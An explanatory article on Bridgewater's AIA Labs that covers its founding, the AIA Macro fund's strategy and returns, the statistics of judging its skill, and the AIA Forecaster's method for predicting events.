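# AIA Labs, Bridgewater's artificial intelligence research and investment unit

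## Bridgewater, Jasjeet Sekhon and the start of AIA Labs

AIA Labs is the artificial intelligence research and investment unit of Bridgewater Associates, an American hedge fund that manages money for large institutions. AIA stands for "artificial investment associate", after a junior research job at the firm. Greg Jensen, one of Bridgewater's chief investment officers, and the statistician Jasjeet Sekhon founded the unit in 2023. Its goal, according to Bridgewater's *AIA Labs*, is an artificial investor that can "meet or exceed expert human performance" in everything investors do. Chan (2023), in *How 9 hedge funds including Bridgewater, Millennium and AQR are thinking*, described a system that would predict events, come up with investment theories and trade with clients' money. The unit has since opened a fund, AIA Macro, and published research on forecasting and on training AI models. Sekhon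 left for Google DeepMind in 2026.

### Hedge funds, alpha and global macro

A hedge fund is a private investment pool for institutions and wealthy people. Its managers work under looser rules than mutual fund managers. They can borrow to enlarge a position, and they can sell short, which means borrowing an asset, selling it and buying it back later. A short sale earns a profit if the price has fallen. Managers usually charge a yearly fee and keep a share of the profits.

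Clients who pay that much want a return they can't get cheaply elsewhere, so the industry splits returns into beta, which comes from owning a market while it rises, and alpha, which comes from skill. If shares gain 8% in a year and a fund with similar shares and similar risk gains 11%, the alpha is three percentage points, and an index fund would have supplied the other eight for almost nothing. Investors compete for alpha, since one can beat the market only if another falls behind it. Bridgewater's founder, Ray Dalio, concludes in *Principled Thinking and AI Need to Go Together* that what everybody already knows adds little value.

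Bridgewater looks for its alpha in global macro, which means investing in currencies, bonds, shares and commodities based on views about whole economies rather than individual companies. A macro investor who expects inflation to rise in Japan might sell Japanese government bonds short, because higher inflation usually brings higher interest rates and lower bond prices.

Dalio started the firm in 1975 in a two-bedroom apartment in New York and won its first institutional account, $5 million from the World Bank, in 1985, according to Bridgewater's *Our Founder*. The flagship strategy, Pure Alpha, dates from about 1991. By 2009 it held more than $38 billion of the roughly $80 billion the firm managed, Fortune (2009) reported. Pure Alpha aims to hold many bets that are largely unrelated to one another. If all the bets are unrelated and each earns the same return for its risk, return per unit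 of risk grows with the square root of the number of bets, so it is four times as high with sixteen bets as with one. The bets should also depend little on the general direction of markets, and O'Reilly's *Ray Dalio* put the fund's correlation with traditional markets near zero.

### Decades of written rules

Dalio's interest in cause and effect goes back to 1971, when President Nixon cut the dollar's link to gold and the stock market jumped. By Bridgewater's account, Dalio looked for precedents and found that currencies had lost value in much the same way many times, in many countries. One person's lifetime was too short a sample to show the pattern. According to The Economist's *Ray Dalio* (2012), he began writing down his investing rules in the early 1980s and revising them based on how well they predicted events. Jensen has recalled that before computers took over, staff followed the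 rules with the help of egg timers.

Dalio's own toy example of a rule, in a chapter of his book *Principles* that appears in Meaning Ring's *Convert your principles into algorithms and have the computer make decisions* (2019), is a thermostat. The owner wants heat when the temperature falls below 68 degrees Fahrenheit, but never between midnight and 5 a.m. So: if the temperature is below 68 and the time is outside those five hours, turn on the heat. (As printed, Dalio's formula has the hours the wrong way round and would heat the house only in the dead of night. A computer would have obeyed it.)

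An investment rule has the same form, with a reason added. Dalio phrases it as "if this happens, do this because XYZ". In 2011, for example, Bridgewater's rules led Dalio to hold both government bonds and gold. According to Xray Delta's *The Economic Machine*, the reason was that the economy had reached a stage of deleveraging, the long paying-down of debts, at which those two assets would, unusually, rise together. This is probably because weak borrowing keeps interest rates low, which raises bond prices, while central banks create money to compensate, which raises the price of gold.

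Software of this kind is an expert system, in which people supply the understanding and the computer applies it to far more markets than a person could watch. Dalio contrasts it with "mimicking", in which a computer copies patterns without understanding the logic behind them. In the passage that Meaning Ring excerpts, he says mimicking can work in a game with fixed rules but warns that it can easily stop matching the real world.

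Accounts differ on how much Bridgewater relied on algorithms. Dalio said in a Talks at Google appearance (2018) that the firm made all its investment decisions by putting its thinking into algorithms. In *Principles* he makes a more modest claim, comparing the systems to a driver's GPS. Rob Copeland claims in *The Fund*, which Spear's reviewed, that an inner circle of about ten people made the final calls, and Bridgewater has rejected the book's claims. In all of these accounts, people wrote the rules. AIA Labs set out to change that with systems in which, according to Institutional Investor, humans train a machine and the machine determines the rules.

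### From Watson to AIA Labs

Jensen joined Bridgewater in 1996, straight from Dartmouth College. *Bridgewater starts $2 billion fund that uses machine learning for decision-making* (Basak, 2024) reports that he has been thinking since 2012 about how the firm could invest using machine learning, software that finds its own rules in data. In 2012, Bridgewater hired David Ferrucci, who had led the IBM team behind Watson, the computer that beat human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Jensen admired Watson's win but thought the approach was a dead end. In Bridgewater's *Co-CIO Greg Jensen on AI, Our Outlook, and Optimistic Pricing* (2023), he called the win "pure data", with no understanding of why any answer was right. Ferrucci's task was to add a reasoning engine. He stayed until 2021, by Bridgewater's dates, and with the firm's backing launched Elemental Cognition, a company that pairs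 language models with such an engine. Meanwhile, Jensen invested his own money in OpenAI's first funding round and was one of Anthropic's first investors.

Sekhon arrived in 2018, though Bridgewater's *Greg Jensen and Jasjeet Sekhon Recognized as Top AI Experts* dates his arrival to 2016. Basak writes that the firm hired him in 2018 as a chief scientist, but Bridgewater's *Jasjeet Sekhon* gives his first job as head of machine learning. Sekhon (2023), in *Curriculum Vitae*, lists himself as Head of Advanced Data Science and Machine Learning from 2019 to 2023, and as Chief Scientist only from 2023. So he came to run machine learning and became chief scientist when the new unit began. He never had investing responsibilities, according to DZRH's *Bridgewater's chief scientist Sekhon to join Google's DeepMind AI unit*.

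A change in Bridgewater's ownership and advances in language models came together around 2023. Dalio had given up control in late 2022, and Jensen says the new ownership let the firm retain earnings and spend them on projects that would not pay off immediately. Bridgewater also gave language models the test it sets its own investment associates. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, scored about as well as a first-year associate, and GPT-4 did significantly better than the average one. Jensen saw that a firm with one decent artificial associate could run millions of copies of it.

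Bridgewater formed the division in early 2023. By June it had 17 people, Jensen and 16 others who worked on nothing else. The AI team later had more than 20 investors, engineers and technologists, according to Bridgewater's *Nina, Co-Head of AI & ML Investment Strategy*. The division was a small investment for a firm with about $100 billion under management.

### Sekhon's field: causal inference

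Causal inference is the branch of statistics that tries to work out what causes what, which correlations alone cannot show. Some investors lost money by relying on a correlation between gold and real yields (the interest on bonds after inflation). Gold pays no interest, so it becomes less attractive when real yields rise, and its price tends to fall. An investor who knew only this correlation would have sold gold as real yields rose, but by early 2025 its price had climbed more than 90% since 2020. Bridgewater's *Gold Hits All-Time Highs* attributes the breakdown to a change of buyers, with a growing share of demand coming from people outside the United States who wanted an alternative to the dollar. The old correlation depended on who was buying, which data on gold prices and real yields did not show.

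Statisticians make the problem precise with potential outcomes. Every person, company or country has one outcome if it receives some treatment, Y(1), and another if it does not, Y(0). The effect is the difference, and nobody ever sees both halves. What researchers can hope to estimate is the average effect for cases with given characteristics x:

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

Sekhon's background is in political science. He received his doctorate from Cornell in 1999 and taught at Harvard, Berkeley and Yale. An early paper, "The Butterfly Did It", examined whether a confusing ballot in Palm Beach County had caused the unusual vote for Pat Buchanan in the 2000 presidential election. He also helped found the *Journal of Causal Inference*.

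His best-known work on thin data concerns groups of very different sizes. Suppose 50 patients took a drug and 50,000 did not. The obvious method fits one model to each group and subtracts the predictions. But 50 patients support only a crude model, so the subtraction yields differences that come from the crudeness rather than the drug. Künzel, Sekhon and colleagues (2017) proposed the X-learner to get around this problem, in *Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Machine Learning*. It uses the model fitted to the 50,000 untreated patients to estimate how each treated patient would have fared without the drug, then subtracts that estimate from the actual outcome to get an effect for that patient. The method does the reverse for the untreated patients, fits a model to each set of estimated effects, and averages the two with weights that can favour the better-founded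 set.

Bridgewater describes Sekhon's specialty as causal estimates from limited, noisy data, which a macro investor would want. But the X-learner is an imperfect fit because it relies on having one large group, and for many economic questions no such group exists. It also assumes that, once the researcher has accounted for the known characteristics, no hidden factor determines who gets the treatment. Central banks raise interest rates because they expect inflation, so comparing years with and without a rate rise mixes the effect of the rise with the effect of whatever the bank was worried about.

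### Language models and how people train them

A language model is a program that predicts text. Given "the central bank raised interest", it assigns a probability to every possible next word or fragment of a word, and "rates" should get a high one. When the right continuation gets a low probability, training adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of internal numbers, to make that continuation more likely next time. After enough training, the model can summarise a report or write code. Jensen explained in 2023 that the method has a built-in weakness, because a sentence can be a likely continuation and still be false. These fluent errors are called hallucinations.

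An agent is a language model that takes several steps by itself. The model writes an instruction, such as a search or a few lines of code. Ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes the next instruction, and the process repeats until it produces an answer. An agent can therefore look up a figure or do a calculation where a model without tools would have to rely on what it learned in training. However, an early mistake can carry through to all the later steps.

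Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on examples of one task. Outside the big AI companies, the usual starting point is an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. An investor might mark a thousand articles as useful or useless, and the training procedure then adjusts the parameters until the model's answers match the marks. The alternative is to give the model a prompt, a set of written instructions. Many experts can sort the articles without being able to state the rule they use, and Bridgewater's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* points out that a prompt can convey only what an expert can put into words.

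Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model by automatically checking its answers rather than giving it answers to copy. The model attempts a problem several times and earns a reward of 1 for each right final answer and 0 for each wrong one. A common version compares each reward with the average for that problem. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so the successes are 0.75 above it and the failures 0.25 below. Training then makes the reasoning in the successful attempts more likely and the reasoning in the others less likely. This works well for mathematics and code, where a check takes moments, but an investment can take years to pay off, and even then a good outcome may be luck.

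### The case for reasoning about causes

The unit's own argument starts from that shortage of clear feedback. Jensen said in 2023 that there has been only one run of history, even though market data look plentiful. An economic cycle lasts about seven years and a debt cycle can last 70, so a century of prices covers about 14 economic cycles and fewer than two debt cycles. Traders also learn, and once they began to use algorithms, the markets changed and earlier data became a poorer guide to what followed. He compared such data to a lifelong record of your heartbeats, an enormous data set that is "totally irrelevant when you have a heart attack".

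His favourite cautionary tale is Zillow, the property website, which used an AI model to find underpriced houses and then bought them. The company had a vast number of prices, but only from a short period, so it underestimated the cycle that moves all house prices together. It also faced rival bidders, and when it won an auction, the others often knew something about the house that its model did not account for.

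Jensen grants that pattern-finding suits very short-term trading, where data accumulate quickly, and Bridgewater first applied it to things like transaction costs. For macro investing, he proposed a loop in which language models suggest theories, drawing on the great deal of human thinking about economies they have absorbed. Statistical models test those theories against past data, and language models then put the results into words for people or other programs to question. He called using a language model alone to pick stocks "hopeless".

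He has been less consistent about how much these models understand. In 2023 he said that they "pretty much understand the concept of greed" because they had read everything ever written about it, and he considered this their great advantage over statistics. A year later he told Basak that they don't know what greed or fear is, or what the likely causes and effects are. The second view makes the statistical half of the loop, and the human check on it, much more important.

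The unit also requires its systems to explain their conclusions in writing. Bridgewater argues that written reasoning lets researchers find errors, helps the systems learn, and gives clients something they can question. A written explanation may sound plausible but have little to do with how the model reached its answer. Jensen's remedy is to add or remove information and see how the model's conclusion changes. This is better evidence than the explanation alone, though he concedes that it gives only a rough picture.

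The general point about short history and changing regimes seems right, but reasoning about causes may not do much better, as Bridgewater's own record shows. In the past, when share prices fell and interest rates rose, households saved more, companies lost revenue and laid people off, and a recession followed. The firm reasoned from this chain of causes and expected much the same after the rate rises of 2022. But government payments during the pandemic had left households with plenty of cash, and they kept spending. Jensen could explain this afterwards but admitted that he had not foreseen it.

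### Markets as a test of intelligence

Bridgewater also writes that markets were "the first superintelligence that humans created", better than any human at processing information. It calls them an essential benchmark for general AI because they "cannot be hacked or memorized". A benchmark is a standard test for comparing AI systems. Ordinary benchmarks become less useful as models improve or as the answers end up in training data.

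The point about memory holds for live trading, since nobody can train a model on next year's prices, and memory of old ones can do harm. Tracy Alloway, who interviewed Jensen in 2023, had asked ChatGPT for a news article on inflation and got one about how stubbornly low it was, at a time when the Federal Reserve was raising rates to bring it down. But the point fails for tests on past data, which developers need to build and tune a system before they risk money on it. A language model has read about the crash of 2008 and the pandemic of 2020, so it may do well in a test on those years by recalling what happened. The unit had to deal with this problem of leaked answers in its forecasting research.

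The claim "cannot be hacked" is harder to defend. Hacking a benchmark means scoring well without the ability it is meant to measure, and investors have long known how to do this. For example, a fund that sells insurance against market crashes collects premiums in every calm year, so it looks skilful until a crash comes.

Markets are also a very slow test. If a fund earns 5% a year more than cash on average, with yearly swings of about 10%, the uncertainty in its average return after T years is 10/√T percentage points. It would therefore need 16 years for that 5% to be two standard errors above zero, the usual bar for ruling out luck. A fund that earned 10% more than cash with the same swings would still need four years.

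## The AIA Macro fund and its returns

AIA Labs began this slow test in late 2023, when Bridgewater let the lab's systems trade about $100 million of Pure Alpha's money. Basak reports that the purpose was to make sure the technology worked. AIA Macro opened as a separate fund on July 1, 2024, with almost $2 billion from more than half a dozen clients, but Bridgewater (2024) puts the amount raised by that date at $1.6 billion.

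AIA Macro was a $5 billion fund by the end of 2025, according to Sen (2025) for Reuters. Kumar (2026), in *Bridgewater, D.E. Shaw among top hedge fund gainers of 2025*, wrote that it had raised more than $5 billion. It may have shrunk since. Sen (2026), in *Bridgewater’s flagship macro fund gains 8.1% in first half amid market volatility*, put it at about $4.5 billion in mid-2026, although that half-year's gain of 8.1% would have turned $5 billion into $5.4 billion. Either clients withdrew money or the two figures measure different things.

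American regulatory filings give only partial information about the investors. Hedge Funds List's *Bridgewater Aia Labs Macro Trading Company, LP* (2026) reproduces the March 2026 entry for one of the strategy's legal vehicles, in the Cayman Islands. The vehicle had $3.3 billion in gross assets, a minimum investment of $10 million and 14 owners, with 64% of it owned from outside the United States. The rest of the strategy's money is presumably in other vehicles or in accounts for single clients.

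In 2023 Bridgewater's chief executive, Nir Bar Dea, restricted new investment in Pure Alpha, the firm's best-known strategy, and returned some money to clients, expecting a smaller pool to be easier to invest well. AIA Macro also met a commercial need by giving clients another way to invest with the firm.

### How the fund decides

Bridgewater says the unit combines "de-optimized tabular data models, reasoning tools, and LLMs" (large language models) into a "Reasoning Engine" that does investment research. The firm says much less about how these parts fit together, so any step-by-step account is partly inferred.

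A tabular model learns from a table in which each row might be one country in one month, with columns for inflation, interest rates and unemployment, and a last column for how that country's bonds performed the following month. Training adjusts the model until it can predict the last column from the others. These models are precise and don't invent figures, but they easily overfit, matching accidents in past data that won't happen again. With only about 14 economic cycles in a century, a simple model with 14 adjustable numbers could match every cycle's outcome exactly even if the columns had nothing to do with the outcomes, in which case its next prediction would be worthless.

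Bridgewater doesn't explain "de-optimized," but the word probably refers to this problem and means that the unit deliberately stops its models short of the best possible fit to past data.

The tables come from the firm's own database, which Bridgewater calls "bitemporally-modeled". Such a database records both the period each figure describes and the day the figure became known. Suppose a government first reports growth of 1% for a quarter and a year later revises it to 3%. A trading rule tested on the revised figure will seem to predict a boom that no investor could have seen in the data at the time. With both dates, researchers can give a model only what was known on the day of each simulated trade.

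Language models supply context that the tables lack. In the loop that Jensen described in 2023, they propose theories and statistical models check them. *A.I. bull at the world's biggest hedge fund warns about using chatbots* (Taylor, 2023) quotes him as saying that language models are "bad at precision" and that statistical models are precise about the past "but terrible about the future", so neither is enough alone. Jensen has also said that language models help to limit overfitting. He did not explain how, but one possible way is by checking whether a pattern has a sensible explanation. A language model could use interest rates to explain why bonds fell whenever inflation rose, but it may find no good reason for them to fall after good wheat harvests, and the system could then give that pattern less weight. The weakness of this filter is that language models can invent a plausible reason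 for almost anything.

The reasoning tools are the vaguest ingredient. One clue comes from a talk that Aaron Linsky gave with Amazon when he was chief technology officer of AIA Labs. According to Video Highlight's *Generative AI Journeys*, a summary of the talk, he showed a chat interface that answers hard questions by following "blueprints". A blueprint divides a question into steps. Each step calls either a language model or another program, and its output becomes the input of the next. A question about a new tariff might start with a search for earlier tariffs, go on to a calculation of what currencies did after each one, and end with a comparison between those cases and the present. (The tariff steps are an illustration and not one of Linsky's.)

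Bridgewater had also bought a reasoning tool from outside. Elemental Cognition (2023), the company David Ferrucci launched with the firm's backing, announced that Bridgewater would use its research assistant, Cora, which looks for evidence for or against a hypothesis. A reasoning engine would need to do something similar. Neither Cora nor the blueprints have a confirmed role in the fund.

Before the launch, the unit tested its systems on questions with few precedents. Basak mentions two. One was how asset prices would change if Donald Trump won the 2024 election and raised tariffs on Chinese goods. The other was how bond prices would respond to quantitative tightening, in which the Federal Reserve shrinks its bond holdings and private investors have to hold more. The Fed had done this only once before on a large scale, so a model trained only on the tables would have had few examples to learn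 from. The systems' answers are not public.

Jensen runs the fund, and people still help with risk management, data acquisition and trade execution. Bridgewater (2026) names Oliver Simon, who has worked on AIA since it began, as the leader of its investment strategy. Buying data and placing orders may not change the machine's decisions, but risk management can. If a person halves a position before a central bank meeting, that is an investment decision, and public returns can't be used to separate its effect from that of the machine's decisions.

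Bridgewater does not publish most of what an outsider would need to judge the method, including the fund's positions, the design of its models, the rule for turning a view into a position size, and how often people overrule the system. It declined to comment on the fund when Basak reported the launch, and the returns in the press come from unnamed people.

### Renting models through Amazon

Some of the fund's language models come from other companies. At the launch, Basak wrote that the fund relied on Bridgewater's own technology and would add models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity. One way to access such models is Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers language models from several developers through a single connection. Bridgewater had already run its expert system on Amazon's computers for almost a decade.

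Its first announced use of Bedrock was the Investment Analyst Assistant, a tool built on Anthropic's model Claude for junior Bridgewater staff. According to Anthropic's *Claude on Amazon Bedrock now available to every AWS customer* (2023), an analyst could ask for a chart of how the Federal Reserve's tightening had affected commodity prices, and the assistant would write the Python code, work through any errors and draw the chart. Linsky compared its work to that of a first- or second-year analyst, and said it would ask questions when it was unsure how to proceed.

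The unit then used the same service, Bedrock, for its main project. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says Bridgewater is using it to build an artificial investment associate that can analyse data, generate hypotheses and improve itself over time. According to Video Highlight's summary, the team started with Claude because of its general ability and chose other models, including Meta's open-weight Llama series, where they suited a task better. Some steps need a quick answer and others a more thoughtful one. A cheap model can extract a number from a document, which saves money when a system has to read a vast number of documents. Another Amazon tool, Textract, converts tables in PDF files into text that a language model can read.

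Renting language models makes sense for a hedge fund. Jensen said in 2024 that staying ahead with the best model was "unbelievably expensive" and that the lead lasted a couple of weeks. A customer of Amazon's Bedrock can also switch models without rebuilding everything else. But rivals can rent the same models, and investors compete for alpha, so any advantage the fund has must come from something Amazon does not sell, such as Bridgewater's data, its written record of how markets behave, or the way it combines the parts of its system.

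### What the risk disclosure says

One of the more precise public statements about the fund comes from Bridgewater's disclosure on AI. As of December 2025, it said that the firm's artificial investment associate uses AI tools "to generate the investment logic" for the AIA Labs Macro Strategy, which then implements that logic. This fits Institutional Investor's description of a machine that determines the rules. The AI probably produces rules or models that more ordinary software applies to the day's data, rather than simply choosing what to buy each morning.

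According to the same text, Bridgewater "will" use AI tools directly for investment and asset allocation decisions once it determines that the use and oversight are consistent with its obligations to the strategy.

By December 2026, Bridgewater had removed the mention of the AIA Labs Macro Strategy and the sentence about investment logic from the disclosure. It now discusses the firm's portfolio management, trading and risk management in general, and says it "may" use AI tools directly for decisions.

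The wider scope of the new version explains "may" better than a retreat from AI does. Bridgewater could promise that AI will make decisions when the sentence covered one AI-run fund, but not when it covers every Bridgewater strategy, most of which people direct. The new version also still refers to "the Strategy's investment portfolio" without having said which strategy it means, a sign that somebody adapted the old text. The change is therefore evidence that AI has spread to more of the firm's work, but it is little evidence that AIA Macro relies on AI less.

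Both versions warn that the output of AI tools will "inevitably contain a degree of inaccuracy and error", which may be material, and that users may discover some defects only after they start using a tool.

### Returns since 2023

According to Sen, AIA Macro gained 11.9% in 2025 up to December 29, while Pure Alpha gained 33%. Institutional Investor and Kumar both give full-year returns of 11% and 34%. The difference between 11.9% and 11% is too large to be due to rounding. AIA Macro may have lost value in the last days of the year, or the sources may have quoted returns for versions of the fund with different fees.

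The gap between AIA Macro and Pure Alpha was much smaller in 2026. Both gained 8.1% in the first half of the year. Hedgeweek's *Bridgewater’s Pure Alpha up 18.4% YTD as macro strategy rebounds* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, says AIA Macro had gained 16.4% by September 29, compared with 18.4% for Pure Alpha over the first nine months. It gives AIA Macro's annualised return since late 2023 as 13.2%, which must include the $100 million test.

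These numbers also imply a return for the early period. A return of 13.2% a year from late 2023 to September 2026 compounds to between 41% and 45%, depending on the starting month. The gains of 2025 and 2026 compound to about 30%, which leaves between 8% and 12% for the test and the rest of 2024 together. Pure Alpha gained 11.3% in 2024, according to Institutional Investor (2025). The same article reports that AIA Macro was up 6.5% for the year by late September 2025, with 5.6% coming in the third quarter, so it had earned less than 1% in the first half.

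| Period | AIA Macro | Pure Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 to end of 2024 | 8% to 12% (implied) | 11.3% (2024 only) |
| First half of 2025 | 0.9% (implied) | 17% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 5.6% | 8.1% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 4% to 5% (implied) | 5% to 6% (implied) |
| First half of 2026 | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 7.7% (implied) | 9.5% (implied) |

About three quarters of the difference in 2025 arose in the first half of the year, when Sen says Pure Alpha's traders profited from the uncertainty over tariffs. This is awkward for the AI fund because Trump's tariffs were one of the two questions on which Bridgewater had tested its systems before the launch, yet the human traders made far more money from them. The result does not show that the systems' answer was wrong, since a system can predict a tariff's effect correctly and still lose money if it misjudges when the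 tariff will come or how much of it the market already expects.

AIA Macro's 2025 return also looks weak in other comparisons. Macro hedge funds gained an average of 14.96% through November, according to a Goldman Sachs report that Sen cites. Bridgewater's own All Weather, which holds a fixed balance of assets and doesn't depend on skill at picking them, gained about 20%. But AIA Macro beat the main funds of Millennium and Citadel, two of the largest hedge fund firms, by a percentage point or less.

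### Testing the claim of "unique alpha"

In early 2025 Bar Dea told a Bloomberg conference in New York that the fund had produced "unique alpha that is uncorrelated to what our humans do". The newsletter AI Street, which reported the remark, also quoted him as saying the returns were "comparable" to those of the human-led strategies. GMT8 Press reported that he did not disclose a return in the speech.

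"Comparable" was probably fair when he said it, since the implied return up to the end of 2024 is close to Pure Alpha's, but it was out of date by the summer.

"Uncorrelated" is harder to check. Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether two funds tend to do better or worse than their own averages at the same time. Two funds can both make money in every period, as these two did in the table, and still have a correlation of zero. The first half of 2025 supports Bar Dea, because a fund with the same positions as Pure Alpha could hardly have been flat while Pure Alpha gained 17%. The later periods look more alike, but a handful of returns over periods of different lengths isn't enough to show whether the funds are correlated.

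Bar Dea had better data, though not much of it. If two funds are unrelated, the correlation measured over n months will typically differ from zero by about 1/√n. The fund had been open for about eight months when he spoke, so the typical error was 0.35, and a measured value anywhere between about −0.7 and 0.7 would have been consistent with no relation. Adding the test period narrows that range to roughly ±0.5. Daily returns would have given a much more precise estimate, but Bridgewater, which certainly has them, hasn't published them.

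An average correlation also may not show what happens in a crisis, when funds with different methods often turn out to have made the same bet. Early in 2026, several top hedge funds lost heavily after the Iran war broke out. The returns of AIA Macro and Pure Alpha in those weeks would be better evidence of how independent the two funds are than a year of calm months, but the half-year totals don't show them separately.

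There are reasons to expect some overlap. Jensen manages both strategies, and the AI learns from the firm's database and from its investors' written reasoning and feedback. Bridgewater also says that AIA's insights and tools "flow back into Pure Alpha", and predicts that the boundary between human and artificial intelligence in investment research will dissolve. If it does, the two strategies should hold more of the same positions and lose whatever independence they had in 2025.

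How much of AIA Macro's 11.9% return in 2025 was alpha depends on how much the fund tended to move with the stock market. The S&P 500 index of American shares rose 17% that year, about 13 points more than cash. If the fund tended to move 0.4% for every 1% move in shares, about five points of its return came from the market and another four from interest on cash, leaving about three points of alpha. If it had no such tendency, the alpha was about eight points. Bridgewater must know which estimate is closer, but the public figures don't show it.

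### Why a lower return can still be worth having

Low correlation matters because it lets a client reduce risk by more than it reduces return. For example, one hypothetical fund earns 10% a year more than cash, with a volatility of 18%. Volatility is the standard deviation of yearly returns, so in about two years out of three the return falls within 18 points of the average. A second fund earns 6% more than cash, with a volatility of 15%. The second fund has a lower return and a lower return per unit of risk, so a client who could own just one would choose the first.

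Now let the client put 60% in the first fund and 40% in the second. The return is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 6 = 8.4%. The volatility depends on the correlation between them, ρ:

σ² = (0.6 × 18)² + (0.4 × 15)² + 2ρ(0.6 × 18)(0.4 × 15)

With a correlation of zero, the last term disappears and σ is about 12.4%. The client's return falls by less than a sixth, while the risk falls by almost a third. By borrowing to enlarge the whole portfolio until its volatility is back at 18%, the client would earn about 12.2% above cash, more than either fund offers alone.

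With a correlation of 0.8, volatility is 16%, and the same borrowing would bring the return to only about 9.4%. The client would have done better to leave everything in the first fund. A small investment in the second fund helps only if its ratio of return to volatility exceeds the first fund's ratio multiplied by the correlation. The second fund's ratio is 0.40 and the first's is 0.56, so the correlation has to be below about 0.72.

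That bar is low enough that AIA Macro could trail Pure Alpha for years and still deserve a place beside it, provided its true expected return is clearly above that of cash. Bar Dea's claim of independence therefore matters more to the case for the fund than its lag of about 22 points in 2025. But a fund that earns nothing above cash doesn't help at any correlation of zero or higher, so the case still depends on whether the returns reflect skill.

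### How much a short record can prove

Institutional Investor calls the fund "AIA Labs 15", and the number is almost certainly its target volatility. The "Pure Alpha 18" in the same article corresponds to what Bridgewater calls its 18% volatility strategy, and "All Weather 10" matches the 10% volatility that Bridgewater (2019) gave as All Weather's target. (The difference between 15 and 18 explains little of the gap in 2025. Pure Alpha scaled down to 15% volatility would still have earned about 28%.)

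At 15% volatility, the standard error of an average return after T years is 15/√T percentage points. After one year that is the full 15 points, so the 11.9% of 2025 lies only 0.8 standard errors above zero. A fund with no skill and an expected return of zero would do at least that well in about one year out of five. To get two standard errors above zero, AIA Macro would need

T = (2 × 15 / 11.9)² ≈ 6.4 years

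of returns like 2025's.

The fund's return should be compared with interest on cash rather than with zero, because a client can earn that interest without taking any risk. Pure Alpha's published returns include interest on cash, according to a disclosure in Hedgez's *Bridgewater Associates, Inc. (Pure Alpha Fund II)*, and AIA Macro's presumably do too. Cash in dollars paid roughly 4% in 2025, which leaves the fund a return of about 8% above cash. At that rate, it would need about 14 years to meet this stricter standard.

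The longer record is stronger evidence of skill, but still not decisive. Over about 2.8 years, the standard error is 9 percentage points. An annualised return of 13.2% is about 1.5 standard errors above zero, and the roughly 9% left after interest is one standard error above. An unskilled fund would do at least that well about one time in six. The record also includes the test with Pure Alpha's money, which biases it slightly upward because Bridgewater might never have opened the fund if the test had gone badly.

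All of this assumes that the fund's actual volatility matched its 15% target. If volatility was only 10% a year, the same 9% would be about 1.5 standard errors above zero, which is encouraging but below the usual threshold for statistical significance. The actual volatility could be calculated from the fund's monthly returns.

The uncertainty also makes it hard to conclude that the AI invests worse than Bridgewater's people. If the two strategies are unrelated, the difference between their annual returns has a standard deviation of √(15² + 18²), or about 23 points. The 2025 gap in favor of Bridgewater's people was between 21 and 23 points, which is only about one standard deviation.

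Pure Alpha's history shows why one year's return is weak evidence of skill. Kumar notes that the fund earned less than 3% a year between 2012 and 2024, when Bridgewater was much the same firm using much the same approach. Its 34% return in 2025 was nearly two standard errors above zero, which would suggest great skill if considered alone.

Bridgewater writes that its systems "now manage billions of dollars, generating alpha". The claim about billions is well supported, and the claim about alpha is a reasonable guess. The firm adds that every trade gives its systems feedback to learn from. But a whole year of trades is weak evidence of skill and a single trade is almost none, so a system that adjusted heavily to each profit or loss would mostly be learning from luck. Forecasts of particular events give quicker feedback. Researchers can check a forecast of a central bank's next interest rate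 decision within weeks, and they can score hundreds of such forecasts in the year a fund takes to produce one annual return.

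## How the AIA Forecaster predicts events

In November 2025 AIA Labs published *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), which describes a program that takes a yes-or-no question about the future, searches the news and produces a probability. Sekhon is the last of the 14 authors, a position that usually goes to the senior researcher. Bridgewater says the system is for events with "little historical sample", which can't be predicted from past data alone.

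### Judgmental and statistical forecasting

Statistical forecasting fits a mathematical model to numbers, as the tabular models behind AIA Macro do. Judgmental forecasting reasons from news articles, reports and past experience. Alur and colleagues illustrate the difference with a company that wants to predict the price of a building. Recent sales of similar buildings are enough for a decent statistical model. If a newspaper then reports that the foundation of a nearby building is shifting and that building is slowly tilting, anyone can see that this is bad for the price, but the model has no variable for it.

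The AIA Forecaster does only judgmental forecasting on questions of the form "will X happen by date Y?" It can't directly predict the next inflation figure, or how popular a president would be if a recession came. Investors need these forecasts too, but Alur and colleagues leave them to future work.

### The Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gives an 80% chance of an interest rate rise scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the rise comes and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

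The score rewards honest forecasts. If an event's true probability is q and the forecast is p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term on the right is the forecaster's error, which is zero only when p equals q. The second is luck, which no forecaster can remove. If an event has a true probability of 80%, a forecast of 80% has an expected score of 0.16, a forecast of 100% has 0.20, and a forecast of 50% has 0.25. Because luck makes up so much of any score, the differences between good forecasters look small.

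Most tests of the system's parts use 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public benchmark that Ezra Karger and colleagues introduced in 2024. Of these, 76 came from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and the rest from sources such as share prices and chess ratings. One question was whether an AI cyberattack would be widely blamed for an infrastructure disaster costing more than $1 billion in a G20 country before 2025.

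### From a question to a probability

Another question was whether the total return of an index of American corporate bonds would increase between July 21 and August 20, 2024. The system gives a question like this to ten agents, all running OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Each agent chooses its own searches, reads the results and decides what to look up next, without seeing the other agents' work. It then writes out its reasoning and a probability.

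Alur and colleagues print part of o3's reasoning on the bond question. It put the base rate, meaning how often such bonds had gained over a month in the past, at roughly 61%. It added a little for the interest the bonds pay, subtracted a little in case the Federal Reserve kept rates high for longer, and settled on 60%. (It described this as "slightly above the base rate", which it had just put at 61%.)

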